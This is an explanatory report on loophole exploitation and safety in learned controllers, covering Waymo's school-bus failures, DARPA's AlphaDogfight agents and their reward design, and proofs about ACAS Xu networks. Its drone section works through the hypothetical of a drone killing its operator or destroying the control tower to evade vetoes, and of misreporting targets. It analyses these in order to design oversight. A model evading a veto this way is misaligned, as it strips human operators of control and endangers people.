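Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes can mislead here if investigators reuse the planner's own predictions. A planner usually picks the path that scores best under those predictions, so almost any mistake will seem to have earned a better score. Investigators should instead score both staying still and driving past the bus against what really happened, which is that the bus wasn't about to move. If staying still scores higher, the prediction was at fault, but if driving past the bus still scores higher, the objective was at fault.

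### Safer on average

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. The company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In late 2025 it also claimed 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. These are the company's own comparisons, but NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support its claim to be safer than human drivers.

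Some of the figures used against Waymo are weaker evidence than they look. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. That count is not adjusted for miles driven or for who was at fault, and Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per million miles fell.

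A driverless fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail in a specific duty, such as stopping for school buses, because rare situations hardly affect an average. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, two of which happen when a driver passes a stopped school bus. Suppose also that a driverless fleet covering the same distance has five times as many school-bus crashes, or ten, but 80 percent fewer of the other 998, or about 200. The fleet's total is about 210 crashes, still 79 percent fewer than the human drivers had.

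The real violations affect the average even less. An injury-crash rate would leave out every illegal pass of a school bus that ended without a collision, though it would include a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car braked but hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. The crash rate is therefore a proxy that could keep improving while a fleet never complied with the school-bus law, at least until a car hit a child. The law, by contrast, requires drivers to stop whether or not they can see anyone, because a child may step out from behind the bus.

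A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. Human drivers who pass school buses make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's August release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars within weeks. The company can distribute a repair just as fast, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of human drivers. But a fast repair only helps if it fixes the right fault, and violations continued after both of Waymo's main updates.

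Waymo's chief safety officer also made a narrower claim about school buses, telling KSAT that the November update had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). That may be true, since many people drive past stopped school buses, as five did in the January incident. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall filing doesn't give them. Checking the claim would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets.

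Critics reply that matching or beating human drivers isn't enough. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), although school buses run on a timetable every school day.

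Waymo's crash record is a good reason to let its cars keep driving, but it does little to justify tolerating a known failure in one situation, because regulators can restrict the cars in that situation alone. Austin's school district asked for a restriction like this when it wanted the cars off the road during school hours. California imposed one with the freeway ban, which still let Waymo carry passengers on ordinary streets.

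## AI in air combat: a simulated contest, test flights and a thought experiment

Unlike Waymo, some developers of AI fighter pilots have described the objectives they trained them on, and one gave the formulas, so we can trace a surprising tactic back to the score that produced it. Their programs fought in a simulated contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held between 2019 and 2020. Learned agents have since flown a real F-16.

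### How to score in a simulated dogfight

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a precursor to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA programme that aims to have software handle close-range fighting while a human pilot supervises. DARPA chose eight teams for the trials, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Each fight was between two simulated F-16s using only guns.

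The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet (150 to 900 metres) away and within one degree of the direction its nose was pointing. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's entry, give the damage per second as

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

where d is the distance in feet. Damage therefore rose from nothing at the far edge of the zone to 1 per second at the near edge. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after five minutes was a draw. Each agent received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise.

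An untrained agent almost never points its nose within a degree of a moving target, so Lockheed added shaping rewards. It trained three policies separately, then trained a fourth network to choose among them ten times a second. One policy was rewarded for getting behind its opponent and learned to chase tails. For the other two, Lockheed replaced that reward with one based only on how directly the nose pointed at the opponent, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head on.

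Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, also used a simple reward. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that it was based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents with different rewards and network designs. Darcey put the total at 31 years of simulated flight, divided into billions of short time steps. The Aviation Week article also mentions billions of dogfights, which must be a mistake because 31 years is less than a billion seconds.

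Falco learned to attack head on without anyone at Heron telling it to. According to Darcey, the agents became so good at conventional manoeuvres that their fights often ended in draws. Agents that fired at the *merge*, when the two aircraft first meet, won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

### Five wins to nil

Falco beat Lockheed's agent by 16 kills to 4 in the final on 20 August 2020. It then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. Most of Falco's wins were quick kills at the merge, but in the fifth fight Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard and descending towards the minimum altitude. Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0.

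Falco's main advantage was its aim. Suppose two aircraft approach head on at a combined 1,250 feet per second. They cross the 2,500-foot damage zone in two seconds, and the average damage rate over that distance is 0.5 per second, so an aircraft that stays on target throughout does 1 unit of damage. An opponent that is on target 80 percent of the time does 0.8. Both aircraft have the same opportunity to do damage, so the one that holds its nose steadier wins. Heron credited Falco's steadiness to smooth control. Falco issued about ten commands a second, while many of its rivals seemed to issue 50.

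The winning margin was often small. Pope and colleagues report that most rounds of the final ended in the first head-on exchange, and that Falco's aircraft had little health left. Lockheed's agent landed 7 percent more shots, but from further away, so each did less damage. It also seemed to stop attacking within 800 feet and start positioning itself for the next pass.

Its designers suspect that they caused this themselves by multiplying the aircraft's health by ten in training, which they did to give the agents more practice at shooting. In a longer fight, a good position matters more than a quick shot, but in the contest a quick shot could end the fight. This mismatch between training and the contest was not loophole exploitation, because the agent lost points as a result.

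### A loophole in the simulator or a sound tactic?

Falco sometimes came within 100 feet (30 metres) of its opponent before turning away, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail. A U.S. Navy training manual has an equivalent rule, which bans gun attacks within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose because of the risk of a mid-air collision. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE, said that both aircraft in the contest were "routinely" breaking these limits. Banger said that his training habits had made him less comfortable with such passes, and that the AI exploited this.

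The head-on attack can reasonably be called a loophole. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. Pope and colleagues list only two ways for an aircraft to lose, damage from the opponent and low altitude, so flying through wreckage apparently carried no penalty. Real bullets take time to arrive, and they scatter. Keeping a target within one degree at high closing speed also requires knowing its position very precisely, and the simulator supplied that information perfectly. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic. They also warn that shaping rewards in general are "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended".

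But the rules exist to keep pilots alive during training, and they don't define good tactics in war. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* says that the 500-foot rule applies to training and that in the real world a pilot must also consider the adversary, who may have forward-firing weapons. Banger himself said that in combat against a single enemy he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", meaning a shot from near the enemy's nose.

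Whether the tactic is worth its risks depends partly on whether a pilot is aboard. Against other programs, Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses, about 13 kills per loss. Against Lockheed's agent in the final, it lost one fight in five. An air force would hardly accept that loss rate with a pilot in the cockpit, but it might with a cheap uncrewed aircraft.

If Darcey is right about the draws, head-on attacks scored better than conventional manoeuvres, as Knox and colleagues' test for a loophole requires. But to apply the test, we must also know which behaviour is undesirable. The head-on shot is plainly undesirable in an exercise with human pilots, though in war that depends on whether it would work with real sensors, guns and debris.

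Developers could test this by adding sensor noise, bullet flight and damaging wreckage to the simulator, then retraining the agents. If the agents still attacked head on, the tactic would look sound. If they went back to pursuing opponents from behind, the original agents had probably exploited the simulator. Until someone publishes such a test, the case for a loophole seems stronger for Falco's closest passes, because they depended so heavily on perfect information. A head-on shot from further away may well be a good tactic. Javorsek qualified the result in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), saying that the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment".

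### From the simulator to a real F-16

Software that wins in a simulator can fail in an aircraft for mundane reasons. When Lockheed ran its agent on a different type of graphics processor, the same networks given the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. The agent issued 50 commands a second, so these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by training the networks on truncated numbers. A real aircraft adds many larger differences, such as sensor errors, delays and imperfectly modelled aerodynamics.

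Crashing in simulation also destroyed no aircraft. Before the final, Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. The plan for ACE was to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. Darcey said Heron would start with cheap drones, two or three feet in wingspan, "because we are going to crash them". Heron intended to give the drones the opponent's position at first, and to make their information more realistic once they could fly reliably.

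The full-size aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified to test flight software. In early December 2022, developers loaded their agents into it and flew it several times over a few days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Less than three years earlier, the software had controlled only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a live opponent, as DefenseScoop (2024) reports.

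The team made 21 test flights between those dates and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The team began with defensive manoeuvres to establish that the agents could fly safely, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 mph. They were still 20 times as far apart as in Falco's closest passes, so the flights are not evidence that Falco's most extreme tactic would work in a real aircraft.

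Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents, as Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) describes. They could turn the agents off with a switch, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, but never had to take over.

The switch was a useful safeguard during the gradual build-up but less useful at close range. If 1,200 mph was the aircraft's closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a pilot little time to notice a problem and act. Safety in those passes must have depended mostly on limits set beforehand.

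It is unclear from the public accounts how the team enforced those limits. If the agents kept their distance only because training penalised close approaches, they could have learned to fly too close when a good shot was worth more than the penalty. A run-time monitor, separate software that blocks such approaches, would have prevented this.

Twenty-one flights without a takeover are encouraging but limited evidence. The software changed by an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. Even if all 21 flights had tested the same software in the same way, the true rate of flights needing a takeover could be as high as 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The figures also describe only how the team tested the agents and don't measure how well they fought.

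The US Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of an AI agent from the German company Helsing, and part of the flying was against a crewed Gripen. The US Air Force's first two prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their first flights that year. A first flight shows that an aircraft can fly without a pilot aboard, but little about whether learned tactics are safe or effective.

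### The drone that killed its operator

On 1 June 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts his description, in which the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences. A human operator could forbid a strike, so the drone killed the operator. When its instructions ruled that out, it destroyed the control tower the operator used to communicate with it.

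No such simulation took place. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had run one, and Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, but he still called the result "a plausible outcome". The story is therefore not evidence that a weapon has behaved this way, though its argument about incentives could still be right.

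Critics of autonomous weapons said the case still showed an urgent need for human control. Wood, a philosopher who studies the ethics of war, replies that the imaginary drone was already under human control, since a person could stop its attacks. He also argues that tests exist to find such behaviour, and that public outrage over failed tests would encourage developers to hide them. Both points are good, but a test can reveal an attack on the operator only if the simulation includes an operator the drone can attack.

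### A toy model of a veto

Suppose a drone can strike ten targets and earns 1 point for each. The operator vetoes five. A drone that obeys scores 5, while one that avoids receiving the vetoes strikes all ten and scores 10. Assume for now that avoiding the vetoes carries no penalty. The table shows the drone's score under five reward rules.

| Reward rule | Obeys | Kills the operator | Destroys the tower | Flies out of radio range |
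|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per target | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus 20 for killing the operator | 5 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus 20 for destroying the tower as well | 5 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 point per target that the operator has approved | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point per target and 1 per veto obeyed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second and third rules penalise particular ways of avoiding the veto but not others. Designers could keep adding penalties, but the list has no obvious end. Flying out of radio range is especially hard to penalise, because a drone may do it for legitimate reasons, such as following a valley.

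The fourth rule requires approval before each strike, so the drone no longer benefits from silence and loses by cutting the link. But it can gain by making bad targets look good to the operator, for example by reporting a lorry as a missile launcher. The fifth rule gives the drone points for obeying a veto, so obeying is the better choice if avoiding vetoes has even a small disadvantage. However, this also rewards the drone for provoking vetoes. It could line up attacks on ten farmhouses and collect ten points from ten vetoes without firing.

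Avoiding a veto usually has a cost and may fail. Under the first rule, let v be the number of vetoed targets, s the chance that the attempt succeeds and c its cost, measured in targets that the drone no longer has time to strike. The attempt raises the expected score if

s × v > c

Suppose the drone must give up two targets to attack the tower, and the attack works half the time. The expected gain is 2.5 targets if the operator would veto five, which exceeds the two given up, but only one target if the operator would veto two. The drone's incentive to escape control is therefore strongest when the operator disagrees most often with its choice of targets, which is also when the veto matters most.

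### Which weapons fit the model?

The argument needs three assumptions:

- The system can model the veto, or has at least learned from experience that some actions make vetoes less likely.
- It has such actions available, both in training and in use.
- It gets no reward for obeying and no penalty for striking a vetoed target.

It also needs training that gives enough weight to distant rewards, because the drone gives up time now to gain targets later. Lockheed's training gave the reward at each future step 1 percent less weight than at the step before. At ten choices a second, a reward one minute away counted for about 0.2 percent of its full value. An agent trained this way would have little reason to spend a minute disabling a control tower.

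The contest agents also do not meet the first two assumptions. Lockheed's agent received data about the two aircraft and the fight, but none about an operator or a veto. It could move only the aircraft's control surfaces and throttle. Falco had no way to accept human input, so there was no veto for it to avoid. Both agents meet the third assumption, because nobody gave them any orders to obey. The X-62A's agents could have learned to avoid the pilots' switch only if their training had included the switch or something like it.

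Wood lists several autonomous weapons that armed forces already use, including anti-radiation missiles and Phalanx, a naval system that shoots down incoming missiles. An anti-radiation missile steers towards a radar signal, which requires no model of its operator, and it can do little besides steer. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado applied criteria that people had written. No weapon in service is publicly known to meet all three assumptions, though secrecy limits what outsiders can know.

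Future systems may come closer to meeting these three assumptions as developers try to make the systems more useful. Darcey wants agents that accept human input and anticipate what people will do, because Falco would cope badly with a wingman who behaved unexpectedly. Banger imagined a wingman that could predict his decisions with 98 or 99 percent probability. Such an agent could probably also predict a veto. All three assumptions could hold if developers gave control of a mission to a software agent like those that broke into Hugging Face and scored it only on targets destroyed.

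## Proving properties of a neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

A mathematical proof about a learned controller can cover every situation within stated limits, including those nobody thought to test, whereas a test flight shows how the controller behaves in one situation at a time. Researchers developed many of the methods for such proofs on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

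### Why researchers replaced a table with 45 networks

Large airliners already carry a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its variant for uncrewed aircraft, which advises turns to the left or right. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that its designers treated encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty. They used an optimiser to compute the advice, with an objective that weighed the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table.

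The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. The system uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction to the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
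- the previous advice

The researchers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

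Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights. Each hidden unit adds up the weighted values from the previous layer and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is called active when its sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its sum is negative and becomes 0.

### A proof on a toy network

The method is easier to follow on a network with one input and two such units:

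y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. Trying a thousand values of x would leave gaps between them. Interval arithmetic covers all the values at once by tracking the lowest and highest value at each step:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

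These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. They don't account for both units depending on the same x, so they allow the first to output 1 while the second outputs 0, which can never happen.

Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 restores the lost information. Below 0.5, the second unit is inactive, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, it is active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The claim therefore holds in both cases.

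The first unit needed no split because x is never negative. But each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing how to build networks that encode a well-known family of logic puzzles. Every known method for solving such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

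In practice, Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, can often avoid most of the splits. It searches for an input that would violate the claim, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search it lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch, and it splits on a unit only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

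Newer tools use better bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe α,β-CROWN, the winner of an annual contest, which replaces fixed intervals with sloping lines and adjusts their slopes. In the toy network, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never less than α(x − 0.5) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

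The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2, so setting α to 1 gives y ≤ 0.5 without any split. The line gives this bound because it keeps x in both terms, where it cancels.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet (460 to 550 metres) away, and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total.

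Another property applies when the aircraft are far from losing vertical separation and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should then output either the same advice or "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, contradicting the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

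Six of the ten properties held in every network tested. Reluplex timed out on a seventh, which covered nearly the whole range of inputs to one network.

All 42 networks could satisfy the head-on property and still fail to prevent a collision. The property assumes that the aircraft are approaching each other at at least 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in under a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet (6 metres) in that time.

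### Collisions the proofs did not cover

These are *open-loop* properties, which concern one output of one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop by working backwards from collisions:

1. They listed every near-collision, meaning that the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (150 metres) apart. They divided these into 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
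2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led to the collision.
3. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system starts to give advice.

To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. Whenever they traced a collision back to a valid starting point, they reran the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

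The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system, but the analysis still found collisions in the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In one collision, the network advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network's advice turned it back into that path.

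Bak and Tran were able to prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it covers only the version with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once a second. They suggest that a real system could include the rounding, because it would then behave like a large lookup table that engineers can check exhaustively. The rounding would probably make the system's advice slightly worse.

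Random simulation was much less effective at finding these failures. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, it produced about one collision in 21 million encounters. In the collisions found in 150 million such encounters, the aircraft using the system was never flying faster than 343 feet per second. Bak and Tran found a collision at 964 feet per second by working backwards.

It's unclear whether the turn into the intruder's path involved loophole exploitation. If the original objective penalised a collision far more than an alert, flying straight would have scored better in that encounter, so the turn was an error. The table might have contained the same error, or the networks might have introduced it when they compressed the table. Bak and Tran examined only the networks. The turn could also have been a reasonable gamble if the table's designers expected intruders to manoeuvre.

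Developers commonly judge such systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Waymo's crash rate has a similar weakness, because it can improve while the cars keep failing at a specific duty. The networks were an early prototype, so these collisions are not evidence about any ACAS Xu system in service.

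### Rounding errors

A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its calculations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee that they are correct.

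The computer on the aircraft may also round differently from the one that ran the proof, a problem Lockheed encountered with its dogfighting agent. In ACAS Xu, a tiny rounding difference could change the advice when two options have almost the same score.

Ladner and colleagues had to deal with rounding when they judged the 2026 contest. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample even if it fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and the judges could have accepted both answers. In 2026, the inputs had to meet the limits exactly. The judges still accepted outputs that missed by up to 0.0001, but they didn't use them to overrule another tool's proof. In very close cases, the result can still depend on the software that runs the network. Engineers could reduce this risk by proving each property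 with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

### A proof of the wrong requirement

A tool like Reluplex can show that a system meets a written requirement (*verification*), but not that the requirement captures what people want (*validation*).

One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five of the 36 networks tested violated it. The failed proofs led the researchers to notice that the requirement was wrong. They later decided that the violations were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

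A requirement that is too weak gives no such warning, because the proof succeeds. Suppose engineers require a car never to drive into another vehicle. Pan and colleagues' larger networks, which kept the car parked on the slip road, would meet this requirement. A second requirement, that the car must merge within 30 seconds when there is a safe gap, would expose the problem, but only if the engineers thought to include it.

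Proofs make one kind of exploitation harder. A planner can score well on a benchmark by fitting its particular scenes, but a network can't pass a proof this way because the proof covers every input in the stated range. The list of requirements can still become a proxy for safety. If developers retrain a network until it passes every check, they still know little about how it behaves outside the ranges they checked.

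### What verifiers can handle now

Verification tools have become much faster. The ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP, an international contest for these tools, contains 186 checks. They originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Tools now get 116 seconds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed that year, and eleven entered in 2026. In the 2026 contest's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

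The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the judges recorded as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The judges usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, they may miss the error unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Their long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program could check.

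The largest network in the contest classifies images and has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But entrants only have to determine whether its label for one particular picture could change if some of the pixels changed slightly. In the easiest cases, only one pixel changes. Proving that the label can't change, a property called *local robustness*, doesn't establish that the original label was right or that the network would recognise the same object from another angle.

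Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. One benchmark includes networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible, on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One of these networks labelled 57 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 percent that the label was correct and would stay the same under the larger of two permitted changes to the pixels.

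A few of the benchmarks deal with closed-loop safety. In one, a single network combines a controller, the equations of motion and a learned description of a safe region. The tool must prove that the region contains no forbidden states and that the controlled system never leaves it. For the second proof, it is enough to show that no single step from inside the region leads out of it, because the same is then true of every later step. These systems have only two to six state variables.

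### Camera images

Faster tools alone can't solve the problem of specifying properties for networks that use camera images. Engineers can express "an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" as limits on one input, but nobody knows how to express "a pedestrian is crossing the road" as limits on thousands or millions of pixel values. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies handle camera images directly, because the images have so many values and so little structure. Related work on closed-loop systems has mostly dealt with runway landing and lane tracking.

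One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the controller. The contest includes a benchmark of this kind for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position relative to the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The generator turns these into an image for the controller. A verifier then has to cover the possible values of four numbers instead of every possible image.

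The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw snow or a fuel truck, the proof doesn't show how the controller would respond to either. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) use world models, which are learned models of how a scene changes, to analyze whole closed-loop systems. Any resulting guarantee for a real vehicle depends on how closely the world model matches what the vehicle's cameras would record.

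### Why trained weights do not fit aviation's software rules

Aviation regulators usually assess aircraft software under DO-178C, a standard that calls for developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. Reviewers can then find missing functions and code with no purpose.

The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace, since it only multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no reviewer could identify which of ACAS Xu's 13,000 weights implement "turn right when an intruder approaches from the left", or which are unnecessary.

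*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, outlined what a new standard would need. SAE describes the document as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing the new standard under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. It will give guidelines for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning and for showing that they are safe. Their presentation at an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

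The European regulator, EASA, is writing rules as well as guidance. It published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and plans a third, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. In the guidance, EASA asks developers to analyse whether a system is trustworthy, provide evidence about how they built and trained it, consider the people who will work with it, and reduce the remaining risks. They must also define its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

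EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA plans a second proposal for 2026, which would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

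In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and working within existing aviation safety requirements where possible.

### Can data serve as requirements?

Instead of tracing code, developers could treat the training data as part of the requirements. They would define the conditions of use, show that the data cover those conditions and record where each example came from. A reviewer could then at least notice if, for example, the data contained no landings in fog. But examples don't state what should happen in the cases between them, and a network can learn any mistakes they contain.

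ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because researchers can check the networks' outputs against the original table. A network that recognises objects in camera images has no such table, only labelled pictures. Even for ACAS Xu, agreement with the table doesn't show that the objective used to compute the table weighs alerts against collisions correctly.

Reinforcement learning fits this approach even less well, because the controller generates much of its own data as it learns. The reward function largely serves as a requirement, so reviewers would have to examine it for loopholes. EUROCAE lists a separate analysis of the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. This suggests the main standard will not fully cover the training method most associated with loophole exploitation.

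### Learning after certification

A proof applies to one fixed set of weights. The FAA's roadmap therefore distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Learning in service could correct faults sooner and help a system adapt to new conditions. But each change could also introduce a new fault, and the evidence regulators approved would describe an earlier version of the system.

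Developers could compromise by collecting data in service, retraining the network on the ground and repeating the checks before installing the new version. This is practical for networks as small as ACAS Xu's, since the contest's 186 checks take at most six hours. It would be much harder for a large camera-based system, where much of the evidence comes from tests. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a method for continuous safety assurance throughout a system's life. Regulators would still have to decide how large a change needs a new approval, and even a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

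## Safety standards for self-driving cars

Carmakers follow different safety standards from aircraft makers. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes most of the car standards, and companies generally follow them by choice or because a customer insists. Each standard deals with a different source of danger. A planner that exploits a loophole in its objective is hard to fit under any of them, because every part may be working as designed.

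### Cars with no faults

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily a driver could stay in control. The higher the rating, the stricter the development process must be.

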